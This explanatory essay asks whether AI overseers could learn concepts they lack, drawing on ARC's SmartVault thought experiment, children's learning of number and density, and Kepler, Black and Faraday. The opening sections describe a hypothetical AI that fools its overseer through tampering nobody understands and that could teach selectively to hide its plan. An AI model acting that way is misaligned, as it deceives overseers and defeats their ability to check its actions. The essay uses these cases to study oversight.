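# Learning new concepts in order to supervise AI systems that represent the world differently

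## What it means for an overseer to lack a concept

An overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person who judges whether its outputs and actions are correct and acceptable, either during training or in use. Overseers can make mistakes for ordinary reasons, such as haste or missing information, but also because the judgement depends on a concept they do not have. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people could acquire such a concept, and whether they could do so in time for it to be useful.

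The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control, built a thought experiment around problems of this sort. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond and whose many sensors and actuators are run by an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the vault carried out those actions. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage people would rate well. People don't have to understand the actions themselves, many of which are too complicated for them to understand anyway.

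People are rating footage, which can look fine even when the vault is empty. Christiano and colleagues work through several ways this could happen. In the hardest case, the system exploits the fact that transistors can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person, through physical principles that no human understands. The diamond disappears while the camera goes on showing it, so the overseer sees nothing to object to.

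### A missing fact, a missing skill, a missing concept

An overseer of the same vault could also be fooled in much simpler ways. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The overseer knows what a fake diamond is but doesn't know that this is one. Telling them so in a single sentence would correct the mistake, and a better camera might too.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A human observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer had all the concepts needed to detect the tampering but lacked the time, patience or skill to think of number 9. The observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it.

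Failures of this kind are already common. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% of the items right. On the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model had answered wrongly, they got 36.7% right, and committees who saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers, each with a short rationale, got only 20.6%. The comparison is observational, so the help may not be the whole cause of the drop. Every item had a reference answer based on experts or a curated key, so somebody already had the concepts needed to judge it. Some raters may have lacked a concept that the experts had, but we can't distinguish that from hurry or inattention using these figures.

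The transistor attack is different because telling the overseer about it would not help. The explanation would have to use unknown physics that the overseer has no words or ideas for. More time would help only if the overseer spent it learning something new. This is what it means to lack a concept. People differ in which concepts they lack, and a trainee may lack one that a colleague can quickly teach. In the vault example, nobody has the concept, and only the system under oversight represents the effect.

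A complication in ARC's own example is that the overseer can understand that the diamond is gone without understanding how it was taken. Cotra made this point in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, saying that the means of the theft may be beyond human comprehension so long as the outcome is not. It would be harder for an overseer to decide whether an unfamiliar outcome was acceptable if they needed the missing concept to say what the outcome was, because they could not simply ask what had happened and get an answer they understood.

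### The basic terms

A *concept* is a unit of thought that lets its holder form beliefs, questions and predictions they could not form without it. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) give the example of a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. The child saw the pouring, so they aren't missing any facts. Rane and colleagues say that an adult has the concept of volume and the child does not, which is why the two may never agree on a fair share of juice.

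An *ontology* is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person or a machine uses to represent the world. For example, a gardener's ontology includes weeds, while a botanist's divides plants into species, none of which is a weed as such. Two ontologies can differ without causing difficulty. In the vault example, a person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag" while the predictor records what is at each point in space, but a simple rule turns the coordinates into the human description. An *ontology mismatch* is a difference that leaves some concepts in one ontology without a simple counterpart in the other.

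Christiano and colleagues describe several ways a machine's concepts might differ from a person's. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while a machine models only atoms. Or a machine might forecast the distant future using strange principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a messier case, in which the machine's internal workings don't resemble anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

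It is harder to say how far today's systems hold concepts that people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point to the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move came from a general pattern no human player had thought of. This is a guess, because nobody has yet identified the pattern, and a program can also find a surprising move by searching further ahead than people do. Better evidence comes from chess, where researchers extracted new patterns from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

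People usually learn things without changing their ontology. In *belief revision*, a person's beliefs change but the concepts used to state them stay the same, as when someone finds out that the neighbours have a dog called Fido. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls this an ontic shift. It reserves "ontological shift" for a change in whole classes of things, such as deciding that there are no dogs and that the category had always been an illusion.

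*Conceptual change* is a change in the concepts themselves. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), the psychologist Susan Carey reports that many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. They have one notion, roughly "how heavy it feels", where adults have two, weight and density. Correcting the belief about Styrofoam won't help much, because the child has to split the notion in two and at the same time rethink what counts as matter. Carey calls the set of concepts before such a change CS1 and the set after it CS2, or more plainly, the old system and the new system.

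Two systems of concepts are *incommensurable* when nobody can state the beliefs of one using the concepts of the other. The word comes from mathematics, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend popularised its use for successive scientific theories in 1962, and many readers took them to be attacking the rationality of science. Rane and colleagues give the example of a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton who both talk about "motion". The Aristotelian uses the word for a subject that includes changes of quality, while the Newtonian uses it for the mechanics of projectiles.

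Incommensurability need not be total. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* recounts how Kuhn narrowed the term over the years, from a wholesale disparity of methods, observations and concepts to a local failure to translate some of a theory's terms. Carey also uses it for local differences, where a few connected concepts change while much stays constant. An overseer and a machine could therefore agree about diamonds, robbers and rooms but share no terms for what went wrong in the memory chip. Failure to translate a concept also doesn't rule out learning it. Carey expects adult readers to learn the child's notion of heaviness by building it up in their own minds, even though no adult phrase is equivalent to it.

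*Expressive power* is the range of thoughts someone can state using a system of concepts. A child whose concept of number covers only the counting numbers cannot think of one half as a number, and will assume that every number has a next one. For comparison, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) note in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that a programmer can keep writing new Python programs without ever adding to what Python can express.

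Not every new concept adds to expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi describe *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which contestants jump onto a pivoting pole and try to vault a canal. One sentence is enough to explain it because the parts are all familiar. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, call this modest concept learning. In what they call radical concept learning, the learner could not have spelled out the new concept in terms of the old ones. Learning the physics of the transistor attack might be either kind. If existing physics could in principle describe the effect, the explanation might still run to thousands of pages, which would be little help to a person with limited memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue more generally that because people have limited memory and time, combining old concepts into a new one can widen what they are able to think in practice, even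 if it adds nothing in theory.

### Why children and scientists come into it

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which people learned a machine's concepts. Most of the evidence comes from children and from scientists who developed new theories. Both groups start with one system of concepts and end with another, and both have left records that others can study. Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists think, called the joint use of these records "cognitive-historical analysis". Carey defends it by arguing that some questions have the same answer for both groups, such as what it means to have one concept where others have two. She acknowledges that children get their new words from adults, while scientists have to propose their own tentatively and see whether they are worth keeping.

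An overseer could learn from something that already has the concept, as the child does, but would be an adult with a well-developed set of older concepts and no human teacher, as the scientist was. Parents have no reason to want their child to count badly, and the planets could not benefit from astronomers' mistakes. The vault's system, however, is both the teacher and the thing being judged, and it may have interests of its own. If it taught the overseer about transistors but left out the one effect its plan relied on, the course would still look complete to the overseer.

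This is the main reason for caution in applying findings from psychology and history. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the problem to that of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and has to explain how they work. It adds that concepts so far from our own would make it easy for a system to mislead us. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), who are hopeful about learning from machines, propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, should teach people in conversation. But they accept that this method is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive.

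The history of science is full of changes in how people understood the physical world. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch that deep between an AI and its overseer is a useful mental picture but not very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, which may have no short explanation. Neither a child learning about density nor an astronomer working out why planets move has had to learn something that can't be explained briefly.

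### Four views

*People can learn the concepts.* Carey holds that learners can come to think thoughts that their old system of concepts could not express, through a process she calls bootstrapping, in which they pick up new symbols first and work out the meaning later. Nersessian found the same kind of process in the work of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues want a model to infer what its user already understands and teach new concepts from there.

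The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that no new concept can be learned. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) quotes him telling a symposium that "you can't learn a concept you don't already have". He reasoned that learning means testing hypotheses, and nobody can frame the relevant hypothesis without already having the concept. He did allow that people might acquire concepts in some way other than learning.

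*Learning will be too slow or take too much computation.* Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that people can extend their understanding and that AI assistants could help them do it faster. But they argue that an assistant able to teach people everything the vault's system had learned might take far more computation to train than the system itself.

Some people think overseers don't need to learn new concepts. Some of them, including Christiano and colleagues, would rather have the machine translate. Christiano and colleagues want to train a system to say truthfully whether the diamond is in the room, and to avoid producing a human simulator, a model that answers by predicting what a person would believe. Others expect little need for translation because they accept the natural abstractions hypothesis, an idea associated with the researcher John Wentworth, which holds that the world pushes almost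 any capable learner towards the same basic concepts. Still others would hand most of the checking to AI systems, which would break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

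## How children learn concepts they could not express before

The best evidence that people can gain new concepts comes from childhood. A six-year-old can think of a group as having exactly ten things, which an infant cannot do. Some years later many children, though far from all, come to understand fractions and density, which they could not think about before. Susan Carey's work is the most detailed attempt to explain how children gain such concepts.

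Carey requires more evidence than improvement at a task to show that a child has learned a concept they could not express before. The researcher first has to describe the old and new conceptual systems precisely enough to show that the new one can express something the old one can't. If a real conceptual change separates them, the new system should be hard to learn, and learners should at first take its words as names for things they can already think about. Each child's answers should also consistently fit one system or the other across many tasks that have little in common except the concept.

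Difficulty in learning a word is weak evidence alone that a child has to create a new concept. Carey (2011), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, gives two reasons why children can take a long time to learn what a word means. Sometimes they have to create a new basic unit of meaning, and sometimes they just have very many possible meanings to choose from. Consistent failure across tasks is stronger evidence, because a child who was careless or had missed a fact would probably fail some tasks and pass others.

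### The steps of bootstrapping

The name "bootstrapping" refers to pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps, which is impossible. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, keeps the name partly because she wants to explain a kind of learning that many people have argued is impossible.

The learner starts with symbols, such as words, signs or formulas, and can memorise them and the relations between them before knowing what any of them stands for. A toddler can know that "four" comes after "three" in the same way that an older child knows that M comes after L. Symbols that someone knows only by their relations to other symbols are placeholders.

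The learner then connects some of the placeholders to concepts they already have. These first interpretations cover only part of what the placeholders will eventually mean, and some are wrong.

Most of the learning happens in the next step, modelling. The learner describes part of the world using old concepts and tries to match that description to the structure of the placeholders, adjusting each to fit the other, often many times. The learner can use analogies, thought experiments and limiting cases. In a limiting case, the learner takes a quantity towards an extreme to see whether an idea still holds, for example by imagining smaller and smaller pieces of clay.

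Finally, the learner makes an inductive leap, guessing that a pattern found in a few cases holds in all of them. The placeholders now have a meaning that the learner could not have stated at the start. Fodor said learning could never produce such a meaning.

### Counting

Infants can keep track of quantities in two ways before they learn to talk. One gives them a rough sense of how many things there are. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed seven-month-olds arrays of dots until the infants got bored, then changed the number. Carey reports that the infants noticed a change between 8 and 16, or between 16 and 32, but not between 8 and 12 or between 16 and 24. Whether they notice depends on the ratio between the numbers. Adults have the same sense. If you try to tap 28 times as fast as you can without counting, you may tap anywhere from 14 to 40 times.

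This rough sense cannot represent exactly ten, because ten and eleven are too close together to tell apart. It also cannot represent "one more", because adding one to 2 makes an obvious difference but adding one to 24 makes no detectable difference.

The other system uses one mental symbol for each object. In an experiment from Carey's laboratory, infants aged 10 to 14 months watched an adult put objects into a box that they could reach into but not see into. When three objects went in, the infants reached as if they expected to find exactly three. When four went in and they had taken out only one, they didn't keep searching for the rest. A rough sense of quantity should easily distinguish four from one, so the infants must have been using a different system, which could track no more than three objects. This system has no symbols for numbers, and represents a set of three objects only by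 using a separate symbol for each one.

Children also learn words and endings that mark number, such as "a", "some" and the plural, and some languages have special endings for sets of two or three. Carey notes that no language's grammar marks exact quantities much beyond three. So a child who is about to learn to count can represent "about ten" or "exactly three" but not "exactly ten".

American middle-class children learn to recite the count list shortly after their second birthday. They will also touch objects one at a time as they recite, which looks like counting. Karen Wynn devised a test, usually called give-N, to find out what they understand. In the version used in *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System* (Shusterman, Slusser and colleagues, 2016), the child gets a pile of toy fish and a bowl, and the experimenter asks for a certain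 number of fish. The experimenter then checks ("Is that five?") and lets the child fix any mistake. The next request is for one more fish than the last if the child's answer was right, and one fewer if it was wrong.

A child knows "two", for example, if they correctly give two fish when asked at least two times out of three, can't do the same for three, and rarely give two when the experimenter asks for a larger number. Without the last condition, a child who always handed over two fish would appear to know the word.

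Children learn the meanings of number words in the same stages in every culture where researchers have looked. At first they know only "one". If you ask them for one penny, they give you one, but if you ask for two, three or five, they grab a handful, which is no bigger for "five" than for "two". Shown cards with different numbers of fish, they say "one fish" for a single fish and something like "two fishies" for any larger number. They take all the other number words to mean roughly "some", an idea they already had. They learn "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four", each after several more months. Then they begin to use counting to produce any number they can count to. Carey estimates that this happens one and a half to two years after they learn to recite the list of number words, while Shusterman and colleagues put it at two to three years.

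Children who reach the last stage are also better at correcting themselves. When they count a set and find it too large, they take something away. Carey reports that children at the earlier stages almost always add more, even when they have just counted to six while trying to make a set of four.

In Carey's account, the memorised list of number words is the set of placeholders. Children get their first meanings for "one", "two" and "three" by combining the system for tracking objects with the grammar of their language. They then notice an analogy between the order of words in the list and the order of sets that each have one more object than the last. This lets them infer that if a number word refers to a certain quantity, the next word refers to one more.

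Comparisons between languages support the part of this account that involves grammar. Chinese and Japanese don't mark plurals on nouns, and children who speak them learn what "one" means several months later than English speakers do, even though they learn the count list at the same age. Russian uses one set of endings for two, three and four and another for five to ten. Russian children who know only "one" or "two" give smaller handfuls for "three" than for "six". Carey also cites Peter Gordon's work on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with words for roughly one, two and many. They have both of the infant systems but no count list, and they don't represent large exact numbers. This suggests that growing up isn't enough to acquire the concept without the symbols.

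Evidence from bilingual children suggests that the final stage of learning to count involves more than learning what words mean. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* (Marchand, Schoener and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which children who could not yet use counting were at different stages in their two languages about two-thirds of the time. For example, a child might know "two" in French but only "one" in English. Children who could use counting in one language, however, could generally use it in the other. They seem to have needed to learn the small numbers word by word in each language, but to learn how counting works only once.

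It is less clear what children know when they first pass the give-N test. Carey originally took passing to mark the leap. In a 2008 study by her and Barbara Sarnecka, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, only children who passed knew that adding objects to a set means moving forwards in the count list. *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) found less understanding. The 84 children it tested could all pass, but they often didn't know which of two numbers in their own count list was larger, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one.

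*Starting small* describes children who know that adding one to five makes six but can't say what adding one to twenty-five makes, though they can recite "twenty-five, twenty-six" in order. They seem to have learned individual facts but not yet a rule. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, found that children grasp that every number has a successor that is one greater at about five and a half to six. That is roughly two years after they pass the test and more than three years after they learn to recite the list.

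These results don't fit Carey's account well. She says that children pass or fail give-N together with other tasks, including working out how many things there are after someone adds one. But many children who pass give-N cannot do this for larger numbers. They may first learn counting as a procedure that produces the right number of fish, and later work out why it succeeds. In *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, Barner (2017) also rejects her starting point and argues that children don't learn the integers from perceptual systems at all.

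None of these critics has found evidence that infants have the concept of exactly ten, so children do end up able to think something new. But we know less about how they learn to do so than Carey's account implies, and they may learn in small steps over several years rather than in one leap.

### Fractions

Carey treats the move from counting numbers to fractions as another increase in expressive power. In the old system, adding is counting up and multiplying is adding repeatedly. In the new system, a number is any point on a line that you can write as one whole number over another. There are infinitely many numbers between any two, so no number comes next after a half. The new system also depends on division, which the child can't build out of operations on counting numbers. For example, repeatedly subtracting 4 from 3 never gives three-quarters.

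Pupils first interpret lessons about fractions using what they know about whole numbers. For instance, a pupil might say that an eighth is more than a quarter because eight is more than four. Researchers have asked children to order fractions and decimals and justify the order, to explain what the top and bottom numbers of a fraction are for, and to say whether there are any numbers between 0 and 1 and whether you would ever get to 0 if you kept dividing by 2. Carey reports that each child's answers are consistent across these tasks, so researchers can predict from a child's performance on one how the child will do on the others.

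Many people never complete this change. About half of the students who take the SAT, an American university entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals, even after years of lessons from teachers who wanted them to succeed.

### Weight and density

Learning to count adds to what a child can think, but learning about density also means giving something up. In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) studied how children aged 3 to 9 think about size, weight, density, matter and kinds of material. They wanted to know whether one concept can split into two as a child grows up, and whether young children's concepts belong to something like a theory.

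The child's single notion, which Carey glosses as "degree of heaviness", works well enough in everyday life, but the child's related concepts also differ from an adult's. For the child, something is physically real if people can perceive it and it can affect other things, and only some real things are heavy. The child thinks of objects, liquids and air as very different sorts of thing, and finds air hard to tell apart from nothing. An adult counts all three as matter, and believes that every bit of matter has weight and that weight measures how much matter there is.

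A child with the old concepts will say that a single grain of rice weighs nothing. They can't feel any heaviness in it, so they are right according to their own concept of weight. TERC, an American education research organisation, asked third graders (about eight years old) about a tiny speck taken from a ball of clay. All of them had agreed that the ball had weight, but about 90% said the speck had none. Over half of those children said it didn't take up any space either, even though they could see it.

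A second task tests for density more directly, without using the word. In TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*, children compare three cylinders of the same size and find that brass is heavier than aluminium, which is heavier than Delrin, a hard plastic. They then see a sliver of brass next to a large chunk of aluminium and say which is made of the heavier kind of material. At the start of third grade, fewer than 20% were consistently right on this and two similar comparisons. Most of the others judged by how heavy the pieces felt, although they had just seen that brass was the heavier material.

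A teacher could write on the board that density equals weight divided by volume, *D* = *W*/*V*. Children who understand division can read this, but only as "something equals something else divided by something". They interpret "weight" as degree of heaviness, "density" means nothing to them, and most have no concept of volume yet. Carey argues that the formula is still useful at this stage, as a placeholder.

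Carol Smith designed a teaching sequence that teaches pupils what the formula means. According to Carey, they begin with things they can observe and describe in their own terms. They find that larger pieces of the same stuff give proportionally larger readings on a scale, and that objects of different sizes can weigh the same. They try to predict what will float, and they sort things, including gases, into material and immaterial.

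Next, pupils use whole numbers to represent weight and volume, and then use division to work out the weight and volume of very small things. Pupils who say that one grain of rice weighs 0 grams also know that 50 grains weigh something, which would be impossible if each grain weighed nothing. They then weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance. This is meant to show them that when something seems to weigh nothing, it may just be too light for the scale or their hands to detect.

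Pupils turn to boxes and dots only after this. The boxes are all the same size and the dots are spread evenly among them. Pupils first explore the pictures without reference to anything physical, and discover that they can work out the number of dots, the number of boxes or the number of dots per box from the other two. They then let boxes stand for volume and dots for weight.

Suppose one block has 12 dots in 3 boxes and another has 12 dots in 6 boxes. The blocks weigh the same, but the first has 4 dots per box and the second has 2. If you cut one box off the first block, the piece has 4 dots, a third of the original weight, but it still has 4 dots per box. A child who thinks only about degree of heaviness can't say that one of these quantities changed and the other didn't, but they can see both in the picture.

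Liquids can have dots too. In a liquid with 3 dots per box, the first block sinks and the second floats. The floating block settles with 4 of its 6 boxes below the surface, because 4 boxes of the liquid contain 12 dots, the same as the whole block. Carey says that pupils find this part especially satisfying. At the beginning they had understandably found no rule for floating, since a heavy log floats and a light pebble sinks.

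Smith (2007) tried the sequence with four classes of eighth graders, aged about 13 or 14. *Bootstrapping Processes in the Development of Students' Commonsense Matter Theories* compares interviews and written tests from 42 of them before and after the sequence. Their ideas about matter, size and weight were consistent with one another both times and changed together, as Carey would expect if the students were moving from one system of concepts to another.

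Shorter units have had modest results. *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change* (1992) describes two computer-based versions, one of 8 lessons tested on 18 pupils and one of 16 lessons tested on 22. They were "moderately effective in helping some but not all" of the pupils to separate weight from density. The longer one seemed to work better. Pupils who had already begun to suspect that two quantities were involved gained the most.

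TERC's Inquiry Project was much longer, running from third to fifth grade. According to TERC's *Methods*, researchers interviewed the project's pupils four times over two and a half years, and interviewed a control group with ordinary science lessons three times. The table shows, for three of the tasks, the share of pupils who gave the adult answer.

| Task | Start of third grade | Taught pupils, later | Control pupils, later |
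|---|---|---|---|
| A visible speck of clay has weight and takes up space | under 10% | 60% (end of third grade) | about the same as at the start |
| The heaviness of a material doesn't depend on how much of it there is | under 20% | over 60% (end of fifth grade) | about 30% |
| There are countless possible weights between 40 g and 120 g | 2–3% | about 20% (fifth grade) | 17% |

TERC was assessing its own curriculum and didn't interview the control pupils at the start. But TERC's *Comparisons with the Control Students* reports that the control pupils had done as well as the taught pupils on state reading and maths tests at one school, and better at the other. Good teaching therefore seems to have roughly doubled the number of pupils who could tell a heavy object from a heavy material, though more than a third of the taught pupils still couldn't do so reliably after two and a half years.

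The last row is a problem for the idea that a whole system changes at once. By the end of third grade, most of the taught pupils accepted that a speck has weight, but they were no better than the other pupils at recognizing that weight varies continuously. Carey counts both as signs of the new system and expects them to appear together.

Ordinary teaching does worse. Hashweh (2015), in *The complexity of teaching density in middle school*, tested 1,645 seventh graders in 51 West Bank schools after their lessons on density and found that they understood it poorly. He also helped teach a special two-week unit to a class of 29, which had a moderate effect. Students who already had a basic understanding again gained more. Carey says that a large proportion of secondary school students never make the change, and Hashweh cites research in which college students still confused density with weight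 and volume.

Hashweh thinks Carey's explanation is incomplete. Pupils confuse density with volume as well as with weight, and in his view they need to picture matter as tiny particles, packed more or less tightly, before they can understand why something becomes less dense when it is heated. He also mentions Heidi Kloos's proposal that children have trouble because they expect both weight and volume to increase density, when the two affect it in opposite directions. That could explain some wrong answers about density, but not why a child would say that a speck of clay weighs nothing, since judging weight doesn't involve a ratio.

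His most serious point is that small changes in a task can change how well children do. Smith and her colleagues concluded in 1985 that children of eight or nine had separate concepts of weight and density, but few children of about that age could tell them apart on TERC's test. If results depend on the task in this way, the consistency that Carey relies on may be partly due to the choice of tasks.

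### What carries over to adults

Carey believes that adults bootstrap in the same way, and she finds the same steps in the work of scientists such as Kepler and Maxwell. The difficulties also continue after childhood. The students taking the SAT were nearly adults, and the college students who misunderstood density had probably known the formula for years. An overseer who could repeat an AI system's explanation, and even calculate with it, might also be working with placeholders.

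These durations are a poor guide to how long an adult would take. A two-year-old who is learning to count is also learning to talk, and Shusterman and colleagues note that the timing depends heavily on the child's vocabulary and on how much their parents talk about numbers. Nobody teaches a toddler counting for several hours a day, but adults can study full-time. Adults also already have division, graphs and algebra to use as models, and they can deliberately test a guess about what a new term means.

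But they also have more to overcome. Carey points out that early arithmetic lessons entrench the belief that numbers are for counting, and this belief makes fractions hard to learn. Experts in a field might have similar trouble with a concept that conflicts with what they know, though the teaching studies suggest that any partial insight would help.

Children can learn to count partly because they already recognise sets of one, two and three, so they know what the words should mean in a few cases. They can also feel heaviness before they know anything about density. Adults learning a concept from a machine may have no such familiar cases, and someone would have to find or invent them. Smith could design the boxes and dots because she understood density herself and had spent years studying what children think instead.

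## How scientists formed new concepts

Unlike a child learning to count, a scientist who forms a new concept has nobody to learn it from, so the history of science is the best record of people coming to think something that nobody around them could. Nersessian (2009) points out in *Conceptual Change* that such changes are too rare and too slow for researchers to expect to observe one in a laboratory. Historians have to reconstruct them from notebooks, letters, publications and instruments.

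### Kepler's force from the Sun

In the sixteenth century, most European astronomers believed that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe. They thought that crystal spheres carried the planets around it in perfect circles, and that a spirit kept each sphere moving. They also thought the heavens were made of a substance not found on Earth, so nobody expected earthly physics to apply there. Astronomers looked for mathematical regularities in the sky, not for causes. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre in 1543, but he kept the circles and needed 34 of them.

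*Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change* (Gentner, Brem and colleagues, 1997) traces how Johannes Kepler arrived at the idea of a physical force that moves the planets. In his first book, published in 1596, Kepler noticed that the outer planets take longer to go round than their longer paths can explain, so they must move more slowly. He reasoned that either each planet had a soul that moved it, and the distant planets had weaker souls, or a single soul in the Sun moved all the planets, and its push weakened with distance.

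Kepler chose the single soul and called it the *anima motrix*. He knew little about it except that it moved planets, near ones faster than far ones. The term was a placeholder, and he developed it by analogy with light, which also comes from the Sun and weakens with distance. Writers on optics had explained that light weakens because the same amount spreads over a larger area as it travels. Kepler suggested that the power to move planets weakens in the same way.

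Kepler developed the comparison at length in *Astronomia Nova* (1609), where he had to answer the objection that the Sun doesn't touch the planets. Gentner and Markman (1997) note that physical scientists, including Newton some 80 years later, found action at a distance abhorrent. Kepler replied that light does much the same, since it leaves the Sun and lights up a planet without being detected in the space between.

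Kepler also examined where the comparison failed. The Moon blocks sunlight during an eclipse, but the planets don't stop, so the moving power couldn't simply be light. People at the time believed that light acts instantly, whereas planets take time to move. Kepler argued that light and the moving power both travel instantly, but light only has to act on a planet's surface, while the moving power has to move the planet's whole body, which takes time.

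The hardest mismatch was in how light and the moving power weaken with distance. Light from the Sun spreads over a sphere, whose area is 4π*r*² at distance *r*, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Kepler needed the moving power to be half as strong at that distance. He still believed, with Aristotle, that an object's speed is proportional to the force pushing it and that it stops when the pushing stops. To get the weakening he needed, he argued that the moving power acts only in planes at right angles to the Sun's axis. It would then spread round a circle, whose circumference is 2π*r*, and its strength would halve when the distance doubled.

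Kepler couldn't use light to explain why a planet comes closer to the Sun and then moves away again, so he used magnetism. William Gilbert had proposed in 1600 that the Earth is a giant magnet, and Kepler extended the idea to the Sun and the other planets. The Sun would attract a planet while one of the planet's poles was nearer and repel it while the other pole was.

Meanwhile Kepler was trying to find the orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations, the most accurate anyone had made. His best circular model differed from them by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He gave up the circle, spent a long time on an egg shape, and finally accepted an ellipse. Six ellipses replaced Copernicus's 34 circles. The historian Owen Gingerich, whom Gentner and colleagues quote, estimates that predictions of the planets' positions became nearly a hundred times more accurate.

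In 1621 Kepler reissued his first book with notes on how his views had changed. He wrote that readers who replaced the word "soul" with "force" would have the principle of his celestial physics. He had once believed that a soul moved the planets, but he concluded that the cause had to be physical because it weakened with distance, as light does. By 1621 he was calling it the *vis motrix*, or moving force. The change had taken him up to 25 years.

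Gentner and colleagues tested whether the comparison with light could have produced Kepler's conclusions. They wrote out his beliefs about light and about the moving power as logical statements and gave them to a computer program. The program finds relations that two subjects share, such as one quantity falling as another rises, then carries over whatever else is connected to those relations in the better-known subject as possible facts about the other. It inferred, as Kepler had, that the moving power travels through space, thins out without any of it being lost, and has no detectable effect until it reaches a planet.

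But the researchers chose which beliefs to give the program, so the result shows only that the conclusions follow from the comparison. Kepler's own 1621 note is better evidence that he used the comparison to reach them, though he wrote it long afterwards. The historian Bruce Stephenson also argues that Kepler gave *Astronomia Nova* its confessional style partly to win over other astronomers.

### Heat and temperature

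A cup and a bathtub full of boiling water have the same temperature, but the bathtub of water contains far more heat. Scientists had thermometers for more than a century before they clearly distinguished heat from temperature. Children have to make a similar distinction between weight and density.

The Accademia del Cimento was a group of experimenters in Florence, active from 1657 to 1667, who built excellent thermometers. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that the group had a single concept, "degree of heat", where later scientists have two, heat and temperature. The experimenters thought of a hot object as a source that acts on whatever is near it, and of a cold object as a source of cold. In one experiment they put 500 pounds of ice in front of a curved mirror and placed a thermometer where they expected the reflected cold to gather. The thermometer fell, and when they covered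 the mirror it rose. They were measuring how strongly a source affected the thermometer, and did not separately ask how much heat had moved from one place to another.

Joseph Black, a chemist in Glasgow, separated the concepts of heat and temperature in about 1760. In his lectures, he discussed an experiment by Daniel Fahrenheit that mixed hot mercury with an equal volume of cooler water. Suppose the mercury starts at 150 degrees and the water at 100. Someone with a single concept of heat might expect the mixture to reach 125. Someone who thought that denser materials hold more heat would expect it to stay close to 150, because mercury is over 13 times as dense as water. Black gives the result as 120, which means the mercury cooled by 30 degrees but warmed the water by only 20.

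Black concluded that the mercury lost the same *quantity of heat* that the water gained, and that this quantity changes the temperature of different materials by different amounts. In modern notation the rule is *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, where *Q* is the heat gained or lost, *m* the mass, *c* a number that depends on the material, and Δ*T* the change in temperature. Nobody could see or directly measure *Q*. Like the children's formula for density, the rule related the new term to other quantities before anyone knew what the term referred to.

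He then showed that heat can enter something without warming it. He hung two glass globes in a room at 47 degrees Fahrenheit, one containing ice and the other the same weight of water at 33 degrees. The water reached 40 degrees in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours to melt and reach 40. If heat entered both globes at the same rate, the ice took in 21 times as much as the water, which was enough to warm the same weight of water by 147 degrees. Only 8 degrees of this appeared on a thermometer, because the rest of the heat had gone into melting the ice.

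About a hundred years passed between the Florentine group's work and Black's, although no one person worked on the problem for that long. Once Black had the two concepts, he and others pictured heat as a fluid that soaks into matter. Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues named this fluid caloric in 1787.

### Maxwell's electromagnetic field

In the early nineteenth century, many physicists thought electric and magnetic forces acted directly between objects, with nothing happening in the space between. Michael Faraday disagreed. Iron filings scattered round a magnet settle into curves, and he came to think that these "lines of force" showed something real. In 1832 he left a sealed note with the Royal Society in London recording his belief that magnetic influence takes time to travel outwards.

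Historians have disagreed about when Faraday first had the concept of a field. Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, thinks they disagreed because they were looking for when his idea met a definition. In her view, he was contributing to the concept from at least 1832, before he first used the word "field" in his diary in 1845, and several people continued to develop it.

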